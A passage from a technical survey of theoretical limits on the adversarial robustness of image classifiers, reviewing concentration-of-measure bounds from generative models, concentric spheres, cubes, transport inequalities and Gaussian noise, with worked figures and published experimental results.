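| In-distribution robustness | 0.10 | 0.0048 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
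| Unconstrained robustness | 0.10 | 0.00023 | 0.00020 | 0.0020 |

In latent space, where the limit doesn't depend on the generator's smoothness, the SVHN networks reach about 40% of the limit and the CIFAR-10 networks between 16% and 23%. The gap is much wider in image space. The limit on SVHN is 26 times the best network's unconstrained robustness, and on CIFAR-10 it is 50 times the adversarially trained network's. Even if the adversary has to stay within the generator's outputs, the limit is about 12 times the best network's robustness on either dataset.

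Most of the slack probably comes from the generators, which are not very smooth. The vulnerability is severe only if the Lipschitz constant of the rescaled generator is much smaller than √d, which is 10 here. The SVHN limit corresponds to a slope of about 23 if the latent step was 0.158, and about 10 if it was 0.36. For CIFAR-10, the same steps give slopes of about 6 and 3, respectively.

Theorem 2 shows that in-distribution robustness need not exceed twice the unconstrained robustness. On SVHN, the ratio between the two falls from 8.5 for LeNet to 2.2 for ResNet-101, and Fawzi and colleagues suggest that more complex classifiers come closer to the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, however, the ratio rises from 21 for VGG to 30 for the more accurate Wide ResNet, and it falls to 4 only with adversarial training. That training made the network ten times as robust to unconstrained perturbations but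 only 40% more robust within the distribution, so it mostly removed weaknesses outside the generator's outputs.

### The CIFAR-10 limit as a distance

The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On this scale, the average image has a length of about 29, so a limit of 0.10 times that length is a distance of about 2.9. However, DCGANs normally produce values between −1 and 1, and Fawzi and colleagues do not state which scale they used. If they used −1 to 1, the average image has a length of about 27 and the limit is 2.7, or about 1.4 on the 0-to-1 scale. The answers differ because moving the zero point from black to mid-grey roughly halves the length of an image.

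Either way, the limit is between three and six times the usual budget of 0.5, so the published figure doesn't limit how robust a classifier can be at that budget. We can extrapolate to 0.5 by assuming that the limit came from a latent step of 0.158 and that image distances shrink in proportion to latent steps. Theorem 1 then implies that at least 5% of images are within 0.5 of an image the classifier labels differently, or at least 10% if the limit is 1.4. Even in that case, a classifier could withstand every perturbation of that size on 90% of images.

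### How reliable is the estimate?

Gradient ascent may miss the largest change within distance t, so it can underestimate the modulus but not overestimate it. The true limit may therefore be higher than the published one. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) also uses gradient ascent to estimate smoothness, for a flow-matching model that traces lines, and warns that the results are not certified upper bounds.

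The limit can also be too high, because the theorem assumes that the nearest other class lies in the direction in which the image changes fastest. If it lies in a direction in which the image changes more slowly, smaller perturbations are enough to reach it, and no classifier can achieve the limit. Fawzi and colleagues suspected that their image-space limit was loose for this reason.

The limit also applies to DCGAN images rather than photographs. Theorem 4 covers real photographs, but Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi did not report δ, the distance between real and generated images. That distance could easily exceed the limit. Even the best flat 100-dimensional approximation to CIFAR-10 is about 4 away from the photographs on average, although a curved one could do better. Many DCGAN images are blurry mixtures of objects, which may explain some of the low scores. The adversarially trained network's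 0.0020 corresponds to a distance of at most 0.06, which is surprisingly small for a network trained to resist attacks.

Finally, the limit applies to a perturbation's norm, which doesn't directly measure how noticeable it is to people. A perturbation of norm 2.9 spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values changes each by about 5% of its range and might be hard to see. Fawzi and colleagues left open the problem of finding similar limits for measures closer to human perception.

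### A separate generator for each class

A conditional generator uses a separate function for each class, so it can keep the classes apart without any of those functions being steep. The original argument also fails for the true labels, because no change to the latent vector turns one class into another. In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) derived a limit on robustness for this case by expanding the error region instead of the class regions.

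Suppose class i has probability pᵢ, and the classifier gets a fraction αᵢ of its images wrong. Suppose also that, for all but a fraction κ of latent vectors, the generator for class i changes the image by at most Lᵢ per unit of distance in a neighbourhood large enough for the budget. The latent vectors of the misclassified images have Gaussian probability αᵢ, and an image budget of ε allows a latent step of at least ε/Lᵢ. Applying the Gaussian inequality within each class and adding up gives

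adversarial risk ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(αᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − κ.

If every class has an error rate of at least α, and L is the largest of the Lᵢ, robust accuracy is therefore at most

1 + κ − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L).

For α = 5%, ε = L and negligible κ, the limit is 74%. It is weaker if only the overall error rate is fixed, because a classifier can then put all its mistakes in one class, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any growth in the others. With ten equal classes, the limit rises to about 92%. The limit of about 75% holds only if each class has at least 5% error, though Zhang and colleagues state it for every classifier with at least 5% error overall.

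They tested the bound on images from two conditional generators. One was an ACGAN trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the other was BigGAN, which generates photographic images of the kinds of object in ImageNet. They chose ten BigGAN classes similar to those of CIFAR-10, shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and called the result ImageNet10. They then trained classifiers on the generated images, so the theorem and the measurements applied to the same data.

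To estimate L, they drew 1,000 latent vectors, compared each with 2,000 random neighbours within a distance of 0.5, and recorded the largest ratio of image change to latent change. Their estimate, the 99.9th percentile of these ratios, was around 8 to 10 for most digits and 10 to 15 for most BigGAN classes. They set α to 1.5% for the digits and 15% for ImageNet10, close to the error rates of their best networks.

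| Images | ℓ2 budget | Limit on robust accuracy | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated MNIST | 1.0 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Generated MNIST | 2.0 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| Generated MNIST | 3.0 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet10 | 1.0 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet10 | 2.0 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet10 | 3.0 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The published limits match the formula in which every class has the same minimum error. On ImageNet10, as the perturbation budget rises from zero to 3, the limit on accuracy falls by 5 percentage points, while the accuracy of the best network falls by 56. The geometry of the generated data therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the network's drop in accuracy.

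Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random neighbours underestimate L. The error could be large. If a generator stretched only one of 120 latent directions, the steepest of 2,000 random directions would have about a third of the maximum slope. But a larger L would raise the limit and widen the gap, so their main finding doesn't depend on an accurate estimate.

For comparison, they trained a single unconditional GAN on MNIST and estimated its Lipschitz constant at 27. They report that, with this constant, the bound of Fawzi and his co-authors is vacuous for perturbations smaller than 3. This is true of the simplified formulas, which give negative probabilities for such short latent steps, but the exact formula still implies that at least 18% of images are within distance 3 of an image the classifier labels differently.

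They also searched for adversarial examples among the generators' own outputs. The networks were much more robust to these than to unconstrained perturbations, and on ImageNet10 this in-distribution robustness came close to the limit. This matters because the in-distribution robustness of any classifier f can be achieved as unconstrained robustness by another classifier, which makes f's mistakes on generated images and is right everywhere else, though that classifier must already have the true labels. On ImageNet10 the search had to start from the latent vector that had produced the image, because otherwise it often failed to find any output within a small budget. It may have missed some adversarial examples and so overestimated the in-distribution robustness.

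### Would a better generator give a tighter limit?

Diffusion and flow-matching models imitate photographs much better than DCGANs do. If they work directly on pixels, the latent space has as many dimensions as the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10). The latent step is still 0.158, so Theorem 1 can guarantee that a quarter of images lie within 0.5 of an image the classifier labels differently only if the generator's Lipschitz constant is at most 3.2.

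No generator that reproduces CIFAR-10 can be that smooth. If a function of a standard Gaussian vector changes by at most L per unit of distance, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds its variance by L². A generator's L must therefore be at least the standard deviation of the data in any direction. Differences in brightness between CIFAR-10 photographs alone give a standard deviation of about 7 in ℓ2 distance. With a single Lipschitz constant of 7, Theorem 1 places a quarter of images within 1.1 of a point the classifier labels differently, and only about 12% within 0.5. A perfect generator would therefore improve little on the DCGAN estimate if that estimate was 1.4.

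Diffusion models would reach this minimum if the data were Gaussian. *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions* (2024) proves that for such data the deterministic map from noise to data is the optimal transport map, which moves points as little as possible on average. The map stretches each principal axis by the standard deviation of the data along it. Salmona and colleagues showed that in one dimension the optimal transport map always has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant.

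Real photographs are not Gaussian, and their generators are probably steeper, because a map must be steep to produce separated clusters. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) explains why sparse data also make the map steep. A region of noise that maps to where generated images are rare must spread over a much larger volume to keep the same probability. In the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, images that were harder to reconstruct from their noise also tended to lie where the map stretched distances more.

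Generators that produce better images may also be steeper. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) compares three diffusion-type models trained on ImageNet and finds that the better the images, the more strongly a single denoising step amplifies changes in its input. But the single-step results give no useful limit on how much the whole map amplifies a change. In the line-tracing model, the estimated Lipschitz constant of the velocity levelled off at around 400. If it stayed at 400 for the whole unit of time, the standard bound would allow the flow to amplify a change by a factor of e⁴⁰⁰.

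Some studies of the whole map from noise to image suggest that the image changes slowly as the noise changes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CCS*, found that the output of diffusion models changes almost in proportion to small and moderate changes in the noise. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that nearby points on a plane through noise space give similar images. But both studies looked at only a few directions, so they could have missed the rare ones in which the image changes quickly.

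Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*, compared random and steep directions in the noise of a flow-matching model of CIFAR-10. A change of length 0.55 in a random direction left the image almost the same, while an equally long change in one of the three steepest directions altered the shape of an aeroplane or a car. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *JIVE*, changed the noise in a much larger model by less than 5% of its length along steep directions. For standard prompts, this increased the average pixel distance between images from the same prompt by about 40%.

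In Fukumizu's examples, neither the aeroplane nor the car changed class. Yet by Theorem 1, two-thirds of latent vectors lie within 0.55 of another class for any classifier with ten equally common labels. Either the pictures shown belong to the remaining third, or the nearest class boundary lies in a direction other than the steepest ones. If the boundary does lie in another direction, a limit based on the steepest direction overstates the perturbation an adversary needs.

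## Which other data distributions give the same conclusion?

A limit that depends on the smoothness of an image generator is reliable only if the estimate of that smoothness is. Several researchers derived limits without using a generator. Some chose data with a distribution simple enough to write down, and others asked which general property of a distribution makes the isoperimetric argument work. Their theorems also rest on different assumptions about the classifier, which determine whether the limits apply to a perfect classifier.

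### Two concentric spheres

The earliest of these results appeared in January 2018, a month before the theorem of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem with two equally common classes. Inputs of one class are distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius 1, and inputs of the other uniformly on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A classifier can separate the classes perfectly by comparing the input's length with a threshold such as 1.15.

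In their tests, the adversary had to stay on the sphere where the input started, so the true label never changed and every adversarial example was a mistake by the classifier. For inputs that the classifier gets right, the three definitions of an adversarial example coincide.

Their Theorem 5.1 concerns the inner sphere. If a classifier gets a fraction α of that sphere wrong, with α at most 1/2, the average ℓ2 distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

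Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√n.

The theorem assumes nothing else about the classifier. Its proof starts from an isoperimetric result by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman that, of all error regions of a given size, a cap lies furthest, on average, from a random point. Gilmer and his co-authors estimate this distance by treating one coordinate of a random point as Gaussian with variance 1/n. The approximation closely matched the results they got by sampling points in 500 dimensions.

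### A 1% error rate on the sphere

Suppose n = 500 and the classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. A single coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere consists of the points whose first coordinate is more than 0.104, or 2.33 standard deviations, above zero. This puts the cap close to the equator, where nearly all the points are. Half of all points lie within 0.104 of the cap, which is also the average distance, and 99% lie within 0.208. Any other error region of the same size is at least as close on average.

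For comparison, two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart, and the two spheres are 0.3 apart. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the average point is 1.37 away from a cap covering 1% of the surface.

Better accuracy increases the allowed distance only slowly. The average can be at most 0.104 at an error rate of 1%, 0.138 at 0.1%, and 0.213 at one in a million. To double the 1% limit, a classifier has to reduce its error rate to less than two in a million.

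The same inequality also bounds the distance from errors to correctly classified points. These points fill 99% of the sphere, so expanding the set they form only slightly covers almost all the errors. A random misclassified point is on average at most 0.015 from a correctly classified one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on this problem, nothing distinguishes adversarial examples from ordinary errors, since almost every error is a small perturbation of a correctly classified input.

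### What trained networks did on the spheres

They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points, half from each sphere. They then searched for errors by starting from a random point and taking small steps that increased the network's loss, returning to the sphere after each step. On the inner sphere, this search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. In one two-dimensional slice, the network misclassified the whole circle where the slice cut the outer sphere.

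The network made no errors on 10 million samples from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is very probably below three in 10 million. At that rate, the theorem would allow an average distance to the nearest error of at least 0.22, so the network was somewhat less robust than it could have been at its level of accuracy. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors, although it might have missed some.

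A second kind of network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. This "quadratic network" adds up the squares of weighted sums of the coordinates. After a suitable rotation of the axes, it assigns a point z to the outer sphere if w₁z₁² + … + w₅₀₀z₅₀₀² is more than 1. It is perfect exactly when every coefficient wᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. But a typical point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so only the average of the coefficients matters for it, and coefficients that are too large cancel out those that are too small. An adversary moves the point towards the axes with the worst coefficients, where they no longer cancel.

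The quadratic network trained on one million points made no errors on 20 million samples, but most of its coefficients were wrong. Gilmer and his co-authors report 325 wrong coefficients in one place and 394 in another. When the network was trained on an unlimited supply of new points, every coefficient ended up in the right range and the adversarial examples disappeared. The first network, which was more general, remained vulnerable with the same unlimited supply.

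Even when they started with the correct coefficients, further training produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps. Training reduces the average loss, which kept falling while the worst case became much worse.

They also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on training sets of different sizes. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. So on this problem the trained networks were almost as robust as their accuracy allowed, and only higher accuracy could have made them much more robust.

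### Classes that fill a sphere or a cube

Real classes rarely cover a sphere evenly. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, allow any class distribution that has a density. On the unit sphere, their bounds depend on V_c, the highest density of class c divided by the density of the uniform distribution. A class that covers the sphere evenly has V_c = 1, and one that covers half of it evenly has V_c = 2.

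Their Theorem 1 applies to any classifier that gives label c to at most half of the sphere's surface. A random input of class c is then either misclassified or within distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

The distance runs along the surface, so the straight-line distance is even shorter. The proof expands the region where the classifier gives any label other than c. This region covers at least half the sphere, so its expansion leaves only a tiny safe area. The fraction of the class inside that area is at most V_c times the area's share of the surface. For two classes that each fill half of a 500-dimensional sphere, at least about 90% of a class is misclassified or within 0.1 of a point given another label.

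The condition that label c covers at most half of the surface excludes at most one label, because two labels can't both cover more than half. The theorem holds even if the classifier never makes a mistake.

For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the natural space is a cube rather than a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues obtain the cube from a Gaussian by applying Φ to every coordinate, which turns each bell curve into a uniform distribution. This map is a generator in the sense of Fawzi and colleagues, with a Lipschitz constant of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. If U_c is the highest density of class c, and label c fills at most half of the cube, the probability of an error or of another label within an ℓ2 distance of ε is at least

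1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published Theorem 2 has 2π instead of π in the exponent, which makes it too strong. It doesn't follow from the paper's lemma, and in high dimensions it fails for a classifier that cuts the cube in half at right angles to a long diagonal.

Suppose two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, so that U_c = 2. In any number of dimensions, at least 98.6% of the points in a class are either misclassified or within distance 1 of a point that the classifier labels differently. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and two random points in a cube with that many dimensions are about 23 apart, so a perturbation of length 1 is small by comparison.

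But the bound weakens quickly as U_c grows. At ε = 1, it reaches zero when U_c is about 145. If the images of a class never use the top 1% of the brightness range, they occupy at most 0.99³⁰⁷² of the cube's volume, which makes U_c at least 26 trillion. The bound then guarantees nothing for budgets below about 3. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also strongly correlated, which raises U_c much further. For a class that lies on a lower-dimensional surface, as the concentric spheres do, U_c is infinite. Shafahi and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody knows the densities of real image classes. They argue, partly from tests with enlarged images of digits, that the spread of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

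For ℓ∞ perturbations of the cube, the limit is weak because it rests on the same inequality as for ℓ2. If a classifier splits the cube in half by whether a single pixel is brighter than 1/2, perturbations of up to 8/255 can change its answer for only about 6% of uniformly distributed inputs. The limit is stronger when there are many classes. If 1,000 classes fill the cube evenly and the classifier assigns each label to a thousandth of it, at least 23% of a class's inputs are misclassified or within 8/255 of a point with another label.

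### Changing only a few values

An adversary may also be free to change some coordinates completely while leaving the rest alone. The distance between two inputs is then the number of coordinates in which they differ, known as the Hamming distance. Shafahi and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that, under the same conditions, an adversary who may change m of the n values can succeed on class c, or the classifier is already wrong, with probability at least

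1 − 2U_c · exp(−m²/n).

For two classes that each fill half of the 3,072-dimensional cube, changing 116 values (just under 4%) is enough to get 95% of inputs misclassified. With U_c = 26 trillion, the number rises to 326. This bound therefore weakens less than the ℓ2 bound when the data is uneven, but the changes can be large and visible.

All of these theorems assume that the classifier labels every point of the space. A classifier that may answer "I don't know" can leave most of the cube unlabelled. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the adversary could still push images into the unlabelled region, which would make the system useless even though it would not mislabel those images.

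### Any concentrated distribution

Spheres, cubes and Gaussians all give the same result because they share concentration of measure. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, generalized this into a theorem about any space with a distance and a probability distribution. The concentration function h(α, ε) is a lower bound on adversarial risk in any such space, but few spaces have a known formula for it at every α. Their theorem uses only how sets with probability 1/2 or more grow, which mathematicians have studied for many more spaces.

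Let k(b) = 1 − h(1/2, b), the largest share of the space that can remain uncovered when such a set expands by b. Theorem 3.2 has two parts:

1. If the error rate α is greater than k(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.
2. If γ is at least k(b₂), then at least 1 − γ of all inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

To prove the first part, suppose that the expanded error region covered at most half of the space. The points outside it would have probability at least 1/2, so expanding them by b₁ would leave out a set of probability at most k(b₁). Since the error region has probability greater than k(b₁), this expansion would overlap it. Some point would therefore be both within b₁ of an error and further than b₁ from every error, which is impossible. The second part follows from expanding the resulting set, which has probability above 1/2, by another b₂.

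This route doesn't require knowing which shape grows slowest, but it usually gives worse constants. For a standard Gaussian, a common estimate is that k(b) is at most exp(−b²/2)/2. With a 1% error rate, this estimate implies that half of all inputs lie within 2.80 of an error, while the isoperimetric inequality gives a distance of 2.33.

The theorem is most useful for normal Lévy families. These are sequences of spaces of growing dimension n, rescaled to keep their overall size roughly constant, in which k(b) is at most k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n) for fixed numbers k₁ and k₂. For a fixed error rate, the perturbation needed to reach almost every input shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Mahloujifar and colleagues' examples include the sphere, the Gaussian, the cube, the solid ball, the rotations of n-dimensional space and the orderings of n objects.

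Another example is the product space, in which an input consists of n independent parts. The parts may be numbers, words or anything else, and the distance is the Hamming distance. If α is the error rate, the share of inputs within m changes of an error is at least

1 − exp(−m²/n)/α.

With α = 1%, about 3.03√n changes are enough for 99% of inputs, which is roughly 168 changes for an input with 3,072 parts and about 3,000 for one with a million. For product spaces, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an adversary can also find such errors in polynomial time. But the independence assumption is a serious restriction, because the pixels in a photograph depend heavily on each other, as do the words in a sentence.

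Mahloujifar and his co-authors also apply the product-space result to training data, since training examples are usually drawn independently. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm, trained on 50,000 random examples, has a 1% chance of producing a classifier that fails on a particular input. An adversary who sees the whole training set can raise that chance to 99% by replacing about 680 examples with other correctly labelled ones.

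### Classes that obey a transport inequality

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, makes an assumption about each class separately. It involves two ways of comparing a distribution ν with the class distribution μ. The 2-Wasserstein distance W₂ is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to travel when one turns μ into ν as economically as possible. The relative entropy KL measures how unusual ν would look to someone who expected μ. If ν is μ restricted to an event of probability q, the relative entropy is log(1/q). The class satisfies Talagrand's transport inequality with noise level σ if, for every ν,

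W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(ν‖μ)).

In other words, a distribution that is far from μ must be very unusual under μ. An argument due to Katalin Marton turns this into a limit on robustness. Let α be the classifier's error rate on the class, and let r be the share of the class that lies further than ε from every wrongly labelled point.

1. Restrict the class to its misclassified inputs. The relative entropy is log(1/α), so this distribution is at most σ√(2 log(1/α)) away from μ.
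2. Restrict the class instead to the robust inputs. By the same reasoning, this distribution is at most σ√(2 log(1/r)) away from μ.
3. Every robust input is more than ε from every misclassified one, so the two restricted distributions are at least ε apart. By the triangle inequality, ε is at most the sum of the two distances.

Solving for r gives Dohmatob's Theorem 2. With ε₀ = σ√(2 log(1/α)), the robust accuracy on the class satisfies

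r ≤ exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/(2σ²)) for ε ≥ ε₀.

At a budget of 2ε₀, robust accuracy is no higher than the original error rate. For a class with σ = 1 and a 1% error rate, 2ε₀ is 6.07. For a standard Gaussian, which also has σ = 1, the isoperimetric inequality gives the same conclusion at a budget of 4.65. The theorem also bounds the average distance to an error by σ(√(2 log(1/α)) + √(π/2)), although one published version omits the 2 under the first root. On the 500-dimensional sphere with a 1% error rate, this bound is 0.19, nearly twice the 0.104 obtained from the cap.

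The theorem covers many distributions, but with weaker constants. It applies to Gaussians stretched in some directions, with σ equal to the largest standard deviation. It also applies to log-concave densities that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian in every direction, and to uniform distributions on closed surfaces with positive curvature. If a generator with Lipschitz constant L produces a class from a Gaussian, then σ = L. Zhang and colleagues later used the Gaussian inequality to derive a sharper bound for that case.

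Dohmatob also states a corollary for ℓ∞, in which the critical budget is smaller by a factor of √n. This corollary is false because its proof uses an inequality between norms in the wrong direction. Suppose a class is standard Gaussian and the classifier is wrong whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. Its error rate is 1%, and an adversary must raise that coordinate by 2.33 to fool it on half of the inputs, no matter how many other coordinates the adversary can change. This agrees with the exact ℓ∞ result of Prescott and colleagues.

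### Why a perfect classifier escapes some of the bounds

The table compares these assumptions with those of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi.

| Data | Distance | Condition on the classifier | Does it limit a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth generator with Gaussian input | Any norm | No label covers nearly all the data | Yes |
| Two concentric spheres | ℓ2 | Some errors on the inner sphere | No |
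| Classes of limited density on a sphere or cube | Along the surface, ℓp or Hamming | The label covers at most half of the space | Yes |
| Any concentrated distribution, using errors | Any | Some errors | No |
| Any concentrated distribution, using predictions | Any | No label covers nearly all the data | Yes |
| Each class obeys a transport inequality | Along the surface, or ℓ2 | Some errors in the class | No |

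As α tends to zero, both Φ⁻¹(1 − α) in the formula for the spheres and ε₀ in the transport inequality tend to infinity, but so slowly that the exception for perfect classifiers is narrow. On the 500-dimensional sphere, even an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ limits the average distance to about 0.41, and no test set is large enough to distinguish that rate from zero. The exception can still matter, because the quadratic network reached zero error.

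Bounds on prediction changes have no such exception. In an appendix, Mahloujifar and colleagues prove one for any concentrated distribution and any classifier that doesn't give almost every input the same label. They divide the labels into two groups so that each group covers a non-negligible share of inputs, then expand the two corresponding regions until each contains nearly all inputs. Most inputs are then close to points from both groups, and at least one of those points must have a different label from the input. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and the classifier gives no label to more than 99% of them, a perturbation of length 5.15 can change the prediction for at least 99% of inputs.

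The adversary can even choose the new label, if that label is common enough. For a standard Gaussian with ten equally common labels, 99% of inputs lie within a distance of 3.61 of an input with the chosen label.

Each of the concentric spheres is concentrated, but the two together are not. The inner sphere holds half of the probability, and expanding it by less than 0.3 adds no inputs from the outer sphere. The bound on changes of prediction therefore doesn't apply at small budgets. For example, the classifier with a threshold at 1.15 is perfect and gives each label to half of the inputs, yet no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes any of its answers. The bound on errors has to treat each sphere separately. A classifier with a 1% error rate overall could make all its mistakes on the outer sphere and be perfectly robust on the inner one.

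Even if people's robustness rules out concentration for photographs as a whole, as in the reverse argument of Fawzi and colleagues, photographs of cats could still be concentrated on their own, and so could photographs of dogs. In that case, only the bounds on errors would remain. Dohmatob presents the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues as a special case of the transport result. The transport result does cover their generator assumption when each class has its own generator, but it doesn't give their conclusion about perfect classifiers, which requires a single concentrated source for all the classes.

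## What does the inequality say about random noise around a single image?

All the bounds so far depend on the distribution of images, which nobody knows for photographs. Ford, Gilmer and their co-authors avoided this problem in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) by adding Gaussian noise to one image at a time. The noisy copies of an image have a Gaussian distribution by construction, so the isoperimetric inequality applies to them exactly.

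### From an error rate to a distance

Let x₀ be an image that the classifier labels correctly. A noisy copy is x₀ + σz, where z is a standard Gaussian vector and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value. Ford and colleagues assume that the noise never changes the true label, so the error region is the set of all points that the classifier labels differently from x₀. Suppose this region contains a fraction α < 1/2 of the noisy copies.

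Measured in units of σ, the noise is a standard Gaussian vector. By the inequality, the share of noisy copies within distance ε of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ).

The lower bound equals 1/2 when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(α), which is positive because Φ⁻¹(α) is negative. So at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error.

If α = 1% and σ = 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, this distance is 0.23. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of about 0.1 · √150,528, or 39. A typical noisy copy is therefore nearly 170 times closer to an error than to the clean image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of 5.5 and the ratio is 24.

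As with the other bounds that start from errors, a classifier that makes no mistakes in the noise escapes this one.

### Why the clean image can be different

The clean image is at the centre of the noise distribution, and nearly all the noisy copies are about 39 away from it. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within a certain radius of the clean image and wrong beyond it, and that 1% of the noisy copies fall outside that radius. Half of the copies then lie within about 0.16 of an error, but the clean image is about 39 away from one. Conversely, a tiny error region right beside the clean image would make it vulnerable while barely changing the error rate in noise.

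If the boundary is flat, the error region is a half-space, and the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is exactly −σΦ⁻¹(α). The distance is at most this large if the error region is convex, and at least this large if the correctly labelled region is convex, as in the example of the ball. The error rate in noise therefore predicts the robustness of the clean image only if the boundary is roughly flat.

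### The test on trained networks

Ford and his co-authors tested five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images, of which one had ordinary training, one had adversarial training and one was trained on noisy images. The other two were Inception v3 networks for ImageNet, one trained on noisy images. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases the network's loss, while keeping the total change within a set limit. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ from the image.

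Most of the results were close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted. However, Ford and colleagues judged the fit from graphs in which each point was the median of 50 images, and individual images can deviate more. For one photograph of a panda, with σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The flat model predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) at only 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri".

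They also tested the isoperimetric bound itself, which needs no assumption about the boundary. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each image, used PGD to search for an error near each copy, and compared the median distance with the bound. The median was close to the bound for all five networks. PGD can miss nearer errors, so the true distances may be further below the bound than the measured ones. Adversarial training increased the distance mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

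They concluded that adversarial examples are no closer than expected from the errors networks make in noise, so strange properties of the boundary are not needed to explain them. This follows from the theorem for noisy images, but for clean images it rests on the observed fit. A flat boundary equally supports the reverse explanation, that networks make errors in noise because the boundary is close.

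They recommended testing defences in noise, which requires no attack. Several published ImageNet defences that others had already broken also failed to improve accuracy in noise. But the test can mislead. An adversarially trained network for MNIST digits resists small ℓ∞ perturbations, yet its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 is 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which makes its boundary far from flat.

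### Networks that withstand random noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that networks are robust to large random noise but not to small chosen perturbations. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial perturbations that fooled them on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. Random perturbations up to five times as long as the adversarial one changed the answer for only 2.6% of the images, while those up to ten times as long changed it for 41%. For two ImageNet networks, random perturbations changed the answer for at most 2.5% of the images, even at ten times the length.

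Their Theorem 1 explains why random perturbations fail. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance r from an image, and a perturbation is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ, with δ at least r. The probability that it crosses the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − r²/δ²)^(n/2).

A random vector spreads its length over all n dimensions, so very little of it points towards the boundary. For CIFAR-10, if the noise has length δ = 10r, where r is the distance to the boundary, the probability that it crosses the boundary is at most one in ten million.

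At that rate, 2,000 attempts would almost never fool the network, yet they fooled it on 41% of the images. The attack may have missed nearer errors, since overestimating the distance by about two-thirds would be enough to explain the result. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing, the flat model instead overestimates how often noise succeeds. It predicts that 2,000 perturbations of ten times the length would fool the network on nearly every image, but they did so on only 57%, so some of the decision boundaries must curve away from the image.

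Sutton and colleagues also model the data. In the simplest case, each of two classes is spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the centres are 0.1 apart, and the classifier's boundary is a flat plane halfway between them. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all of each ball's volume lies close to the slice through its centre parallel to the boundary, so the two balls share less than a millionth of their volume. The classifier is therefore right more than 99.999% of the time, although a perturbation of length 0.1 can fool it on almost every input. A random perturbation of length 0.5 fools it less than 0.4% of the time. Similar results hold for curved boundaries that are graphs of Lipschitz functions over a plane.

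The effect requires a margin between typical inputs and the boundary. If that margin shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, random noise does cause errors.

The two accounts are compatible because "large noise" has a different meaning in each. The table shows the share of noisy copies that end up on the wrong side of a flat boundary.

| Noise length, as a multiple of the distance to the boundary | CIFAR-10 image | 224 × 224 colour image |
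|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 70 million | practically none |
| 24 | 1% | practically none |
| 50 | 13% | practically none |
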